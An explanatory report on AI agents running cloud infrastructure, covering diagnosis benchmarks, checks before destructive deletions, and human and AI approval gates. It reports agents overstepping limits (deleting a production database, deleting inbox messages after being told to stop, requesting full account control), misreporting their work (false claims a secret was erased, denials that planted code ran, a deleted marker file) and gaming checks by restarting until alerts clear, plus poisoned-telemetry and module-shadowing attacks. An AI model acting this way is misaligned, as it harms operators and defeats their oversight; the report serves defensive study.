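In *SREGym* (2026), Clark, Su and colleagues tested how well agents can work out the state of a live system. Each of the benchmark's 90 problems starts an application on a Kubernetes cluster, sends it simulated user traffic and introduces one or more faults. The agent can search metrics, logs and traces, and can use the Kubernetes command line to inspect or change the cluster. It has 30 minutes to submit a written diagnosis and then repair the system.

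Some of the faults are in applications, such as a missing setting or a wrong network port, and others are in Kubernetes itself. The researchers also simulate failed operating-system calls and disk errors.

A few problems involve metastable failures, in which an overload sustains itself after its trigger has gone. In one, the parts of a hotel-booking application wait only 50 milliseconds for each other to respond and retry up to 30 times. The benchmark briefly strains the processors while 3,000 requests a second are arriving. All the internal requests time out together, and the retries keep the application overloaded after the strain ends.

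Clark and colleagues ran every problem with and without noise, meaning small disturbances that end by themselves, such as the restart of an unrelated program or a few lost network packets. The benchmark started two disturbances every five minutes, each lasting two minutes.

A language model graded each diagnosis by answering nine yes-or-no questions, three each about the faulty component, the type of fault and the extent of the failure. A diagnosis needed at least seven favourable answers to pass, so one that was completely wrong on any topic failed. The model's verdicts matched a human expert's on 95 of 100 diagnoses. Automatic checks of the live system tested whether a repair had worked.

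The table gives results over three runs of each problem. The first number in each pair is without noise and the second is with noise. Stratus is an agent researchers built for this kind of work.

| Agent and model | Diagnosed (%) | Repaired (%) | Both in one run (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6 / 62.6 | 75.6 / 76.3 | 60.7 / 53.7 |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0 / 59.3 | 63.7 / 61.9 | 53.3 / 45.9 |
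| Stratus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5 / 51.5 | 78.5 / 61.1 | 54.8 / 39.6 |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4 / 38.1 | 40.4 / 41.9 | 27.4 / 26.7 |

Noise lowered the rate of correct diagnosis by about ten points for three of the four combinations and by two points for the weakest. Repair rates hardly changed, except that the rate for Stratus with Sonnet fell by 17 points. With noise, that combination often ran out of time.

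### Results by kind of failure

Clark and colleagues also divided the problems by origin. They took 34 from two older benchmarks, AIOpsLab and ITBench, and wrote 43 with similar faults in other applications or components. The remaining 13 involve kinds of failure that the older benchmarks lack, including the disk faults and the self-sustaining overloads. The next table shows how often an agent both diagnosed and repaired the failure, again without and with noise.

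| Agent and model | Older problems (%) | Similar problems (%) | New kinds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60.8 / 52.0 | 70.5 / 56.6 | 28.2 / 48.7 |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 57.8 / 51.0 | 61.2 / 50.4 | 15.4 / 17.9 |
| Stratus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.7 / 45.1 | 58.9 / 44.2 | 17.9 / 10.3 |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 27.5 / 27.5 | 32.6 / 30.2 | 10.3 / 12.8 |

The widest gaps in the paper's table are about 46 points, slightly more than the "up to 40 per cent" given in its abstract. The figures for the new kinds are uncertain because each rests on only 39 runs. Claude Code solved 11 of 39 without noise and 19 of 39 with it. Noise is unlikely to have helped that much, so chance probably explains part of the difference.

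No agent correctly diagnosed the disk fault. The database crashed with an "input/output error" because it could not read its files. In nine runs without noise, no diagnosis got more than two of the nine favourable answers. The agents blamed the application's error handling, a caching program or heavy traffic. None suggested reading the kernel's log or the disk's health report, which an engineer would routinely do.

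Each overload had two causes, a bad setting in the application and a limit on the processor time or memory the application could use. Agents reliably found the bad setting, which is visible in traces and configuration. They almost never found the limit, because it produces no errors and they have to look for it in the configuration. Codex found the limit once, but then dismissed the bad setting as a side effect.

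In another overload, a setting made the programs clear unused memory far too often. One agent never looked at that setting. It saw a 300-millisecond gap between two services in the traces and concluded that a network rule was adding 150 milliseconds in each direction. There was no such rule, and the agent's proposed repairs could not have worked.

### Hidden state or plain difficulty?

Noise adds signals and takes none away, so hidden state cannot explain the drop under noise. Clark and colleagues read the agents' records and found that the agents treated the first plausible anomaly as the cause and stopped looking for others. Some found evidence of the real fault but disregarded it because it was unrelated to the disturbance they were investigating. This also happened without injected noise. In one problem, an online shop's front end was missing a setting, and neither Stratus nor Claude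 Code inspected the front end in any run.

The failures on the new kinds of problem are harder to classify. The limits in the overload problems don't appear in any alert, log or trace, but an agent could have read them with one command. An agent that doesn't suspect such a limit won't run the command, so in practice the limit is hidden. The disk fault is less clear because its error message was in the logs, but a disk health report might have shown nothing, since the benchmark simulates the fault in software.

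Gopal and Krishnan tried to measure the two causes separately. They checked the answers that a system built on GPT-5.2 gave about the component, type of fault and starting time of 70 OpenRCA failures, and found 130 wrong answers. A second agent, which had the correct answers, searched the data for evidence that pointed to them. It found such evidence in 120 of the 130 cases and none in the other 10, eight of which concerned the type of fault.

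That would make hidden state responsible for about 8 per cent of the errors. The figure is a minimum, because an agent that already knows the answer can find evidence for it that would not have helped an investigator who didn't. The same model also made the errors and audited them, although two site reliability engineers checked a sample of 30 and mostly agreed with the audit.

Another experiment supports the conclusion that missing information was not the main problem. Gopal and Krishnan had a model turn the audit reports into 158 rules for reading the telemetry. Under one rule, if a program suddenly reads far more from disk, the agent should name disk reading as the cause even if the processor is also overloaded. They gave the rules to the system and tested it on a second deployment that had supplied none of the reports. It solved 28 of 78 cases, compared with 11 without the rules. The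 telemetry was the same both times, so the improvement came from knowing what the readings mean.

Agents fall short on these benchmarks mostly because the tasks are hard. Real companies probably have more hidden state than the benchmarks, because researchers can score an agent only on facts they know, and the applications in SREGym are fresh installations with no former employees, forgotten billing jobs or unexplained time limits. Clark and colleagues also write that a human engineer would pursue several explanations at once until the real one emerged. That may be true of good engineers, but the researchers did not test human engineers.

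### Right answers on incomplete evidence

An agent can name the right cause of a fault without having seen enough evidence to confirm it. In *Cloud-OpsBench*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) recorded 754 faults in live clusters and stored what the usual diagnostic tools returned, so that different agents could investigate the same incident. For each fault, they listed the facts an investigator must establish to confirm the cause. The best of eleven models named the right component and fault in 78 per cent of cases on one application and 68 per cent on the other. GPT-5 gave a correct answer on incomplete evidence in 33.1 and 29.4 per cent of all cases, respectively.

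Clark and colleagues object to recorded incidents because an agent cannot act and see how the system responds. Wang and colleagues use them because the same fault turns out differently in each live run, which makes it hard to compare agents fairly. Recordings seem adequate for checking what an agent looked at before it answered. *DataTrace* (2026) mentions similar findings from OpenRCA 2.0, the successor to OpenRCA, in which a large share of correct answers also lacked support.

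The same pattern appears in repairs in SREGym. Without noise, about 16 to 32 per cent of successful repairs followed a wrong diagnosis, depending on the agent. Some agents recognised a symptom and applied a standard remedy that happened to work, while others noticed that the failure persisted and tried something else. Stratus with Sonnet averaged 3.8 attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.9 after a correct one.

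A repair that works by luck still ends an outage, and human engineers also restart things on a hunch. Trial and error is reasonable when each attempt is easy to undo, but not for finding out which volume is safe to delete.

### Worked example: is this volume in staging?

Suppose deleting a production volume would cost a company $1 million, and an agent is 98 per cent sure that a particular volume belongs to staging. If the 98 per cent is accurate, deleting the volume immediately has an expected loss of 2 per cent of $1 million, or $20,000.

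The agent can first read the volume's label. Assume that the label wrongly reads "staging" on 5 per cent of production volumes, and correctly reads "staging" on 99 per cent of staging volumes. If the label reads "staging", Bayes' rule gives the remaining chance of error:

P(production | label reads "staging") = (0.02 × 0.05) / (0.02 × 0.05 + 0.98 × 0.99) = 0.001 / 0.9712 ≈ 0.00103

For example, 10,000 such volumes would include 200 production volumes and 9,800 staging volumes. The label would read "staging" on 10 of the production volumes and 9,702 of the staging volumes. If the agent deleted all 9,712, it would destroy 10 production volumes, or about 0.1 per cent of the volumes it deleted. It would leave the other 288, about two thirds of which are production.

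The check cuts the risk by a factor of almost 20, but the expected loss is still about $1,030 per deletion. Deleting the volume isn't worth that risk if keeping it costs $50 a month. A company that deleted 1,000 volumes a year this way should expect to lose about one production volume a year. A second check of the same quality, with errors unrelated to those of the first, would reduce the expected loss to about $52 per deletion.

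These results assume that the label is independent of the evidence that made the agent 98 per cent sure. If the agent relied on the volume's name and a script generated the label from that same name, a production volume with a misleading name also has a misleading label. Checking the label then adds no information, and the expected loss remains $20,000. If only half of the misjudged production volumes got their labels this way, the chance of error after the check is about 1.1 per cent and the expected loss is about $10,700.

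Checking which volumes production programs currently have open would be better than checking another label, because the result does not depend on what anyone called the volume. The initial confidence figure of 98 per cent also needs testing, since a model can output any figure, and the PocketOS agent apparently mistook a production volume for a staging one. An operator can test the accuracy of such figures by having the agent classify volumes whose purpose is known.

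### False and planted telemetry

Attackers can exploit an agent's dependence on telemetry. Logs often include text from outside the system, such as the address a visitor requested, so someone without an account can influence what the agent reads. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues examined this risk in *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, which they describe as the first security analysis of AIOps, the use of AI in IT operations.

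In *Subverting AIOps Systems Through Poisoned Input Data*, Schneier (2025) summarises how bogus data led agents to carry out harmful repairs, such as replacing an installed program with an older version that has a known weakness. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that misleading telemetry of this kind caused agents to compromise their own clusters.

Planted text may contain an instruction, as in other prompt injection, or it may just resemble the symptoms of a fault whose usual remedy would help the attacker. A rule against following instructions found in logs would not stop the second kind of attack, because the agent is doing what its operator asked, based on false evidence.

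*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that filtering telemetry by its expected structure blocked the attacks without making the agents worse at normal work. Such a filter is probably less effective against a false reading in the correct format. Operators can also require an agent to confirm a fault before changing anything, using a source that outsiders cannot write to, such as the control plane's own record of a machine. As in the volume example, the agent needs independent evidence, and ten log entries caused by one visitor are not independent of each other.

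### What people can see of the agent

When an agent administers a system, people often learn about the system from the agent's reports, which can be wrong. For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran six agents on isolated virtual machines for two weeks. The agents had email accounts, a chat server and unrestricted command-line access, in some cases with sudo. Twenty AI researchers talked to them and tried to make them fail.

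One researcher emailed an agent called Ash a made-up password, asked it to keep it secret, and later asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting emails. After more pressure, it offered to reset the whole email account, and the researcher agreed. Ash then wiped the email setup on its own machine and reported that the secret was gone, but its owner checked the mailbox on the email provider's website and found the message still there. He also had to reinstall Ash's email program.

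Ash's false report may have been a mistake caused by its limited view. The reset affected only Ash's own machine and cut off its access to the mailbox, so it could no longer check. In a less dramatic case, a researcher asked an agent called Jarvis for all the emails from the past 12 hours, and it listed six. When he asked it to check, it found 18. Shapira and colleagues did not try to estimate how often such errors occur, and most of their testers were looking for problems.

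*Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) studies how AI agents behave under module shadowing. This means placing a file where a program will load it instead of the library it needs, so that the program runs the planted code. The planted code ran in 62 trials. In 46 of these the agent wrote something about the risk while working, but its final report mentioned the security issue in only 13. Some final reports falsely denied that the code had run.

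The researchers established this from a separate log of file changes. The planted code left a marker file when it ran. GPT-5.6 Luna deleted the marker in one trial and overwrote it with a summary of the task in another. Someone who checked only the final contents of the folder would not have known that the code had run, and might have believed the report.

Operators can also catch false reports by giving an agent a task that cannot succeed. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) does this with software that the agent cannot install as instructed, and argues that any reported success must mean the agent took an unintended shortcut. Ash's case suggests that the agent could also be mistaken. The report is false either way, so operators can use such tasks to measure how far to trust an agent's reports.

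In daily work, the obvious remedy is to have a separate program check whether the agent's repair worked. That program has to check for the defect itself, not just the alert. Clark and colleagues note that in 8 of 18 repair problems in ITBench, an agent could succeed by restarting programs until the alert cleared, without fixing the defect. An operator who watches only the alerts would think those faults had been repaired.

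### Making more of the state visible

Some of the missing information is easy to supply. The tool that creates a volume can record its owner, its environment and the programs that use it, which is more reliable than asking someone to type a label later. A scheduled job can compare the configuration files with the running system and list the differences, so that drift is at least visible. Control planes can also handle changes that occur between an agent's check and its action. For example, a deletion request to Kubernetes can specify the version of the object that the agent read, and Kubernetes refuses the request if the object has changed since then.

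Telemetry would be easier for an agent to read if it were better prepared. Gopal and Krishnan observed that an agent with free access to raw data often did not examine all the files and tended to settle on the first anomaly it detected. *EviRCA* (2026) therefore has an ordinary program search the telemetry and extract the evidence, and uses a language model only for the final reasoning. This makes the extraction repeatable, and engineers can test it. However, a fixed program can discard something important. In one of Gopal and Krishnan's cases, the filter flagged lost network packets on the wrong machine because the readings on the relevant machines were below its threshold.

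Operators can make the agent's own work more visible by dividing it into stages. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a diagnostic system with four logged stages, in which engineers could identify the stage that failed, correct it and rerun the rest. Storing everything an agent reads is expensive, so the paper recommends keeping identifiers and hashes (short fingerprints of the data) with pointers to the originals. An engineer could later establish which label or log entry the agent relied on, if the original still exists.

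Telemetry describes what a system does, but an administrator also needs to know what people want from it. Access records can show that nobody has opened a file for three years, but not that the company must keep it for seven. Even a dry run only lists what a command would delete, without showing who still needs it. People can record some of this next to the relevant setting or volume, where an agent can read it. They can't record all of it, and some of it is still undecided, such as whether the company will want last year's test data for a project it hasn't planned yet.

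An agent has to ask someone for the rest, and it can do so only if it recognises that it lacks something. Shapira and colleagues judge that the agents in their study could not reliably recognise when a task exceeded their competence or when to defer to their owners. Ash asked twice before it reset the email account, but it asked the researcher who wanted the message deleted, not the owner who would lose the use of the account.

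## Which operations should wait for a human, and does approval work?

An approval gate is a control outside the agent that holds an operation until an authorised person accepts or refuses it. The agent therefore does not decide when to ask for approval or whom to ask.

Human approval is most justified for destructive operations. Engineers can find and reverse the damage from most mistakes, so checking afterwards is usually good enough, but it doesn't help once the only copy of a database is gone. A person may also know who still needs the data. Few teams delete a production database more than a few times a year, so asking about each deletion takes little time. PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds, and its founder would probably have refused the deletion if asked.

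The argument against relying on an approval gate is that it only works if the reviewer pays attention. In experiments published in 2026, people approved a large share of harmful requests.

### A test for operations that should wait

The name of a command is a poor guide to its danger, as the developer who lost 22 tables to a "diff" discovered. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks like a routine installation but runs whatever code the script contains. A usable test has to consider what the operation would do to its particular target. Four questions cover most cases:

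1. Can people undo it cheaply, using a copy that the operation doesn't also damage?
2. How large is its blast radius?
3. Does it affect production, according to the control plane's records and not just a name or label?
4. Does it change anyone's rights, the logs or the backups?

An operation should wait for human approval if it is hard to undo and removes something that someone may still need. It should also wait if it weakens logs or backups or expands anyone's access rights, even if an administrator could reverse the change in seconds. For other operations, the decision depends on the environment and how many systems a mistake could affect. An agent can safely try a reversible change on one server, but an error applied to every production server at once will reach all users before anyone reverses it.

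| Operation | Can people undo it? | Blast radius | Environment | Rights, logs or backups? | Wait? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart one of ten copies of a service | Yes | A tenth of capacity for a minute | Production | No | No |
| Delete a test database that a script can rebuild | Yes | One team | Staging | No | No |
| Delete the only copy of a month's test results | No | One team | Staging | No | Yes |
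| Change a network setting on every server | Only if administrators can still connect | All users | Production | No | Yes |
| Keep logs for one day instead of ninety | The setting, but not the lost logs | Every later investigation | Production | Yes | Yes |
| Give a program an administrator role | Yes, in seconds | The whole cloud account | Production | Yes | Yes |
| Delete the customer database | Only from a backup | All users | Production | No | Yes |

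Anthropic uses similar criteria in auto mode, a feature of its coding agent Claude Code in which a second AI model reviews actions in place of the user. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the default rules block irreversible destruction as well as attempts to disable logs or change the agent's own permissions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an internal case in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data. Claude chose a role with full control of the cloud account, and auto mode stopped it. A test based only on deletion would have allowed the change because nothing would have been lost immediately.

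*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends that a gate check bans first, then automatic permissions, and send whatever remains to a person. This order prevents a broad permission to run maintenance scripts from overriding a ban on deleting backups.

### When asking is worth the cost

Every approval takes a reviewer's time and delays the work. An operator should ask for one when

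chance that the action is wrong × loss if it is wrong × chance that the reviewer catches it > cost of review and delay

A review is worth the loss it prevents on average. Suppose an agent wants to delete a database, the chance that this is a mistake is 0.5 per cent, the loss would be $2 million, and a reviewer catches 60 per cent of such mistakes. The review is worth 0.005 × $2,000,000 × 0.6 = $6,000. If ten minutes of an engineer's time and a short delay cost $50, the agent should ask for approval.

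Suppose the agent wants to restart a service. The chance of a mistake is 2 per cent, the loss would be $500, and the reviewer is equally good. A review is worth 0.02 × $500 × 0.6 = $6, so the agent should go ahead without one. This is a thousandth of what a review was worth in the previous example, even though the restart is four times as likely to be a mistake.

An outage raises the cost of waiting, which is the right side of the rule. If the outage costs the company $1,000 a minute and a reviewer needs eight minutes to respond and decide, waiting costs $8,000. Holding back a restart that would end the outage then makes no sense. Applied literally, the rule also implies that the agent should delete the database without asking, because the $8,000 cost of waiting is more than the $6,000 on the left side.

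An operator should be wary of that last result, because the delay costs $8,000 only if the deletion would end the outage, which is rare. The other figures also change during an outage. Agents diagnose less accurately when several things are going wrong, and if the chance of a mistaken deletion rises from 0.5 to 2 per cent, the review is worth $24,000. But reviewers also hurry, and if they catch only 15 per cent of mistakes, the value falls back to $6,000. Nobody will estimate these numbers well during an outage, so a team can decide beforehand which repairs the agent may make without asking, and leave deletions off the list.

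The rule leaves out the cost of reviewers refusing correct requests. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested four designs of approval screen, and reviewers refused between 8 and 14 per cent of the harmless requests. If a reviewer refuses one in ten correct restarts and each refusal costs $100 in lost time, refusals cost about $10 per restart on average, more than the $6 the gate saves.

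### How an approval gate works

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Narasimha, 2026), published in October by an independent researcher, presents a detailed design for Kubernetes. It reports no measurements, so it shows how one could build an approval gate but not how well the gate would perform.

In its main example, an alert reports errors in a shop's checkout service. The agent reads the logs and proposes a restart. All its requests pass through a gateway, a program between the agent and its tools, which checks each request against a written policy. The policy covers the tool's arguments as well as its name, because increasing a service's running copies from three to five is routine, but reducing them to zero shuts the service down.

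The policy requires approval for a restart in production, so the gateway suspends the call. The engineer on duty sees who requested the work, the agent's reasons, the call's exact arguments and a dry run of the change. If the engineer approves, the gateway passes the request to Kubernetes, which checks it against its own rules before carrying it out.

The approval applies only to that call. The gateway computes a hash of the tool's name and arguments, and if the agent changes either, the hash no longer matches. Without this check, an agent could get approval to delete the volume "test-7" and use it to delete "prod-7". The approval also expires, so the agent can't save it for later.

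A hash identifies the request but not the state of the system, which may have changed since the engineer looked. Making approvals expire quickly reduces this risk, and operators can add the Kubernetes version check for deletions.

Narasimha sorts operations into four tiers:

| Operation | Development | Staging | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe (read) | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
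| Propose (suggest a change or make a dry run) | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic, but a person reviews and merges the proposal |
| Act (change the system) | Automatic | People receive a notice | Approval |
| Destructive (delete) | Approval | Approval | Refused |

In production, the system refuses the agent's deletions, and no engineer can approve one. The agent can still propose removing something from the configuration files, and a person decides whether to merge the proposal. This is slower, but the reviewer reads the change in a tool made for comparing versions instead of answering a prompt that is holding up the agent. It also prevents an attacker who controls the agent from wearing an engineer down with repeated deletion requests.

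The paper's sample rule for refusing deletions covers the Kubernetes objects that keep programs running but not the storage volumes that hold their data. An operator who copied it would have to extend it or find another way to withhold the right to delete volumes.

The tiers are coarser than the decision rule because they require approval for every restart in production, even where a mistake would cost only $500. By the same calculation, a review is worth $600 for a payment service where a bad restart could cost $50,000, so asking for approval makes sense there. A company could keep the table and exempt a list of restarts where a mistake would cost little.

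### Why an instruction to ask is not enough

An agent told to ask before it deletes anything may not do so. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and continued after she told it to stop. The code freeze at Replit failed in the same way.

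Such an instruction is only part of the text the model processes, along with log entries, error messages and anything an attacker has planted. Narasimha therefore argues that "the model is not a security boundary" and designs every control on the assumption that an attacker already controls the agent. Better models follow instructions more reliably, but an operator can't tell by inspecting an instruction whether the model will follow it next time. An engineer can, however, test whether a gateway blocks a particular call.

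A gate outside the model protects a system only if the agent can't get around it. In Narasimha's design, the tools behind the gateway, not the agent, hold the cluster credentials, and network rules prevent the agent from contacting the Kubernetes control plane directly. A gate on PocketOS's own tools would not have stopped the agent's request, because the agent sent it straight to Railway.

The agent must also be unable to change the gate. The sample rules forbid agents from changing the section of the cluster where they run or Kubernetes's own sections. An agent with the cluster-admin role could rewrite those rules, so a company that grants this role has to keep the gate where the role gives no access.

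### How practitioners answer permission requests

An approval gate leaves the decision to a person, so its value depends on how people decide. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 for *Let the Agent Do It?* and used their answers to design a survey. Of the 115 people who completed it, 107 answered the questions about permissions. Respondents were volunteers recruited through professional contacts and social media, and they used AI agents mainly to write software, so the results may not apply to administrators of live systems.

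Of the respondents, 47.7 per cent said they read permission requests carefully, a third said they skim them, and 20.6 per cent said they approve them by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). A third also said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of using an agent.

Three quarters of respondents said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more closely than other requests, and 69.2 per cent were less willing to allow deletions than other actions. More of them refused root access on principle (56.1 per cent) than refused deletion (23.4 per cent). Interviewees also considered whether they could reverse an action, and one preferred to carry out any justified deletion himself. Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts show whether an action can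 be reversed and how.

All these answers are self-reports, and people may overestimate how careful they are. The survey is better evidence of what people think they should check than of what they check when they are busy.

One interviewee refused several requests from OpenAI's Codex while debugging. The agent eventually stopped asking but kept working, and he couldn't tell whether its new approach stayed within the limits he had set. Salerno and colleagues conclude that people need a way to reject a whole approach as well as a single action. For example, an engineer who refuses to let an agent delete a volume presumably doesn't want it to overwrite the contents instead. When Anthropic's auto mode blocks an action, it tells the agent not to work around the block. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, it returns control to the user. Narasimha's design also stops the agent after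 repeated refusals.

### Fatigue and automation bias

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering too many requests. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's proposals without checking them properly, and it can affect even a reviewer's first decision of the day.

Claude Code's users approved 93 per cent of permission prompts according to Anthropic's earlier article, and 97 per cent according to its August 2026 announcement. A high rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests are harmless. If one request in 1,000 were harmful, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9 per cent. The same users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presented before starting work, so they evidently read some of what the agent shows them. They may, however, reject a plan because they dislike the approach and not because it is dangerous.

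Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Once in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of an ordinary prompt. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

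Fatigue could explain the decline, but about five in six testers approved the command even early in a session. Automation bias or indifference probably explains most of those early approvals. The testers had no project to lose, and Anthropic was comparing them with a product it sells. An administrator asked to approve deleting her own company's database would probably do better than the testers' 13.6 per cent, but nobody has published a comparable experiment with administrators.

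With a detection rate of 13.6 per cent instead of 60, reviewing the database deletion is worth $1,360 instead of $6,000, still far more than the $50 it costs. Asking about the rare operations that could ruin a company therefore makes sense even with a poor reviewer, but the case for asking about everything else is weaker.

Suppose an operations team receives 200 requests a day and one in 1,000 is harmful, an average of one harmful request every five days. The table shows how often the team approves a harmful request.

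| Share of harmful requests caught | Harmful requests approved per day | Average time between misses |
|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 0.02 | 50 days |
| 50 per cent | 0.10 | 10 days |
| 13.6 per cent | 0.17 | Just under 6 days |
| No review | 0.20 | 5 days |

If fatigue lowers detection from 90 to 50 per cent, the team makes five times as many misses and gets no warning of the change. At the rate in Anthropic's experiment, 200 interruptions a day would lengthen the time between misses by less than a day.

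### The argument over skipping prompts

Many users have decided that the prompts aren't worth answering. Claude Code has an option called "dangerously skip permissions", and users of similar tools talk about "YOLO mode" ("you only live once"). Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. According to Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion*, people also use full automatic approval more as they gain experience, and the most experienced users rely on it in over 40 per cent of sessions.

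People who skip approval prompts argue that a prompt nobody reads gives a false sense of safety. They would rather run the agent without interruption in a sandbox, an isolated environment that contains only what the task needs. If the sandbox holds no valuable data or credentials, a mistake causes almost no loss, so under the decision rule the agent doesn't need to wait for approval.

Opponents reply that users often allow more into the sandbox than they realise, such as a working access token. They also worry that someone who stopped reading prompts when agents could do little may keep ignoring them when agents have far more rights. People see the benefit of skipping prompts every day, but the habit may not cause a loss until years later, and then perhaps only once.

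*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of problems with how agents handled files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't show what the command would do (some cases involved both). Because the paper covers only reported problems, it can't show how often skipping prompts leads to a loss. It does suggest that some users allow everything because badly designed prompts present them with hundreds of unclear requests.

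Users who skip approval prompts may still be watching the agent. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt the agent more often. This is sensible for code that the user can still edit, but interrupting offers little protection against a deletion that finishes in seconds.

The sandbox argument, the strongest reason to skip prompts, mostly fails for an agent with administrative access because the operator can't isolate the agent from the production system it is supposed to change. A sandbox can still hold the agent's experiments and keep its credentials separate. Even Anthropic, which made auto mode the default for most of its subscribers in August 2026, recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

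### Fewer and better prompts

The obvious remedy for fatigue is to ask for approval less often. Suppose fixed rules settle 180 of the team's 200 daily requests, leaving 20 for the reviewer, but wrongly allow one harmful request in ten. If the reviewer's attention recovers enough to catch 90 per cent of the remaining harmful requests, one harmful request gets through about every 26 days, including those the rules allow. With the tired reviewer, one gets through every 10 days.

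The calculation assumes that people read more carefully when they receive fewer prompts. Yan's experiment gives some reason to doubt this. In it, 113 people without a professional software background supervised a simulated assistant through 18 everyday actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action and blocked 59.6 per cent of those seven. Another group first set a standing rule ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. This group received about 11 prompts instead of 18, but blocked only 40 per cent.

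Most of the difference came from the participants' own approvals. Those who set rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and approved two thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about, compared with 40 per cent in the group that decided on everything. For example, 17 of 29 people in the group with rules approved permanently deleting an old work timesheet, compared with 12 of 34 in the other group. Perhaps people who had set rules felt that they had already taken precautions. Yan treats this comparison as exploratory, because each person's rules determined which prompts they saw.

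Better evidence supports improving the approval prompts themselves. Hossain and colleagues gave each of 80 volunteers 12 requests to review, half of them harmful, on one of four approval screens.

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
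| The user's original limits and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from supplying the facts. The further improvement from organising them could be chance, since only 20 people used each screen. Half the requests the volunteers saw were harmful, which would make most people suspicious. In real operations, where harmful requests are rare, people probably catch a smaller share of them.

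Good approval prompts take time to read. At 39 seconds each, 200 requests a day would take a reviewer more than two hours, while 20 would take 13 minutes. Reducing the number of prompts helps even if it doesn't make reviewers more attentive, because they then have time to read prompts that contain enough information.

A useful approval prompt for deleting a volume would show, for example, that three programs are using it, that it holds 400 gigabytes of customer data, and that the latest backup elsewhere is three months old. These facts should come from the control plane rather than the agent, which may be wrong about them. Auto mode goes further and hides the agent's explanations from the AI reviewer, so that the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. In one of Anthropic's tests, the reviewer did worse when it could read the agent's messages and tool outputs. A human reviewer needs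 some explanation of the operation's purpose, but the screen can show the agent's reasons separately from the recorded facts.

### Two people, batches and AI reviewers

Two-person approval is an old rule for dangerous operations, and Amazon made peer review mandatory for production access after the Kiro outage. If each reviewer independently catches 60 per cent of mistakes, two together catch 84 per cent. The second reviewer adds $2,400 of protection per deletion for the $2 million database and $2.40 for the $500 restart.

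Reviewers who look at the same screen aren't fully independent, though. Suppose a fifth of mistaken deletions look harmless on that screen, and each reviewer catches three quarters of the rest. Each still catches 60 per cent overall, but together they catch only 75 per cent. They may also read less carefully because they rely on each other. If each then catches only 40 per cent, the pair catches 64 per cent even if their mistakes are independent, hardly more than the 60 per cent one attentive reviewer catches. A company can reduce these problems by having the second reviewer decide without seeing the first decision and check a different source, such as the backup system. Two-person approval also makes it harder for one dishonest or deceived employee to approve a deletion. At night, however, the company has to wake two people.

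In batch review, a person approves a whole list of operations at once. The higher rejection rate for Claude's plans suggests that people may engage more with one large decision than with a stream of small ones. A batch also shows how the steps fit together. But a reviewer can easily overlook one deletion in a list of forty changes, so the list should put destructive operations first or leave them out for separate approval. Once the list is approved, the gate has to refuse anything that isn't on it. Batch review works for planned maintenance, where the agent can write the whole list beforehand, but is less suited to repairing an unfamiliar fault, where the agent chooses each step after seeing the result of the previous one.

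An AI reviewer doesn't tire. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands, while the human testers caught 13.6 per cent. At auto mode's rate, the team with 200 requests a day would miss one dangerous command about every 45 days. The human testers caught only six commands that auto mode let through, so using both would have raised detection by about half a percentage point.

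Auto mode did worse on real cases than on those clearly dangerous commands. Anthropic collected 52 actions in which Claude had gone further than an employee wanted, and the AI reviewer missed 17 per cent of them. In most of the misses examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to the action. For example, someone who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

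The person who gave the instruction knows better than any reviewer what it meant, so it makes sense for an AI reviewer to check every action and block obvious dangers, while a person decides the few cases that depend on what someone intended. Auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of ordinary actions at Anthropic. At that rate, the team in the example would have about one wrongly blocked action a day, so a person could look at each blocked action properly.

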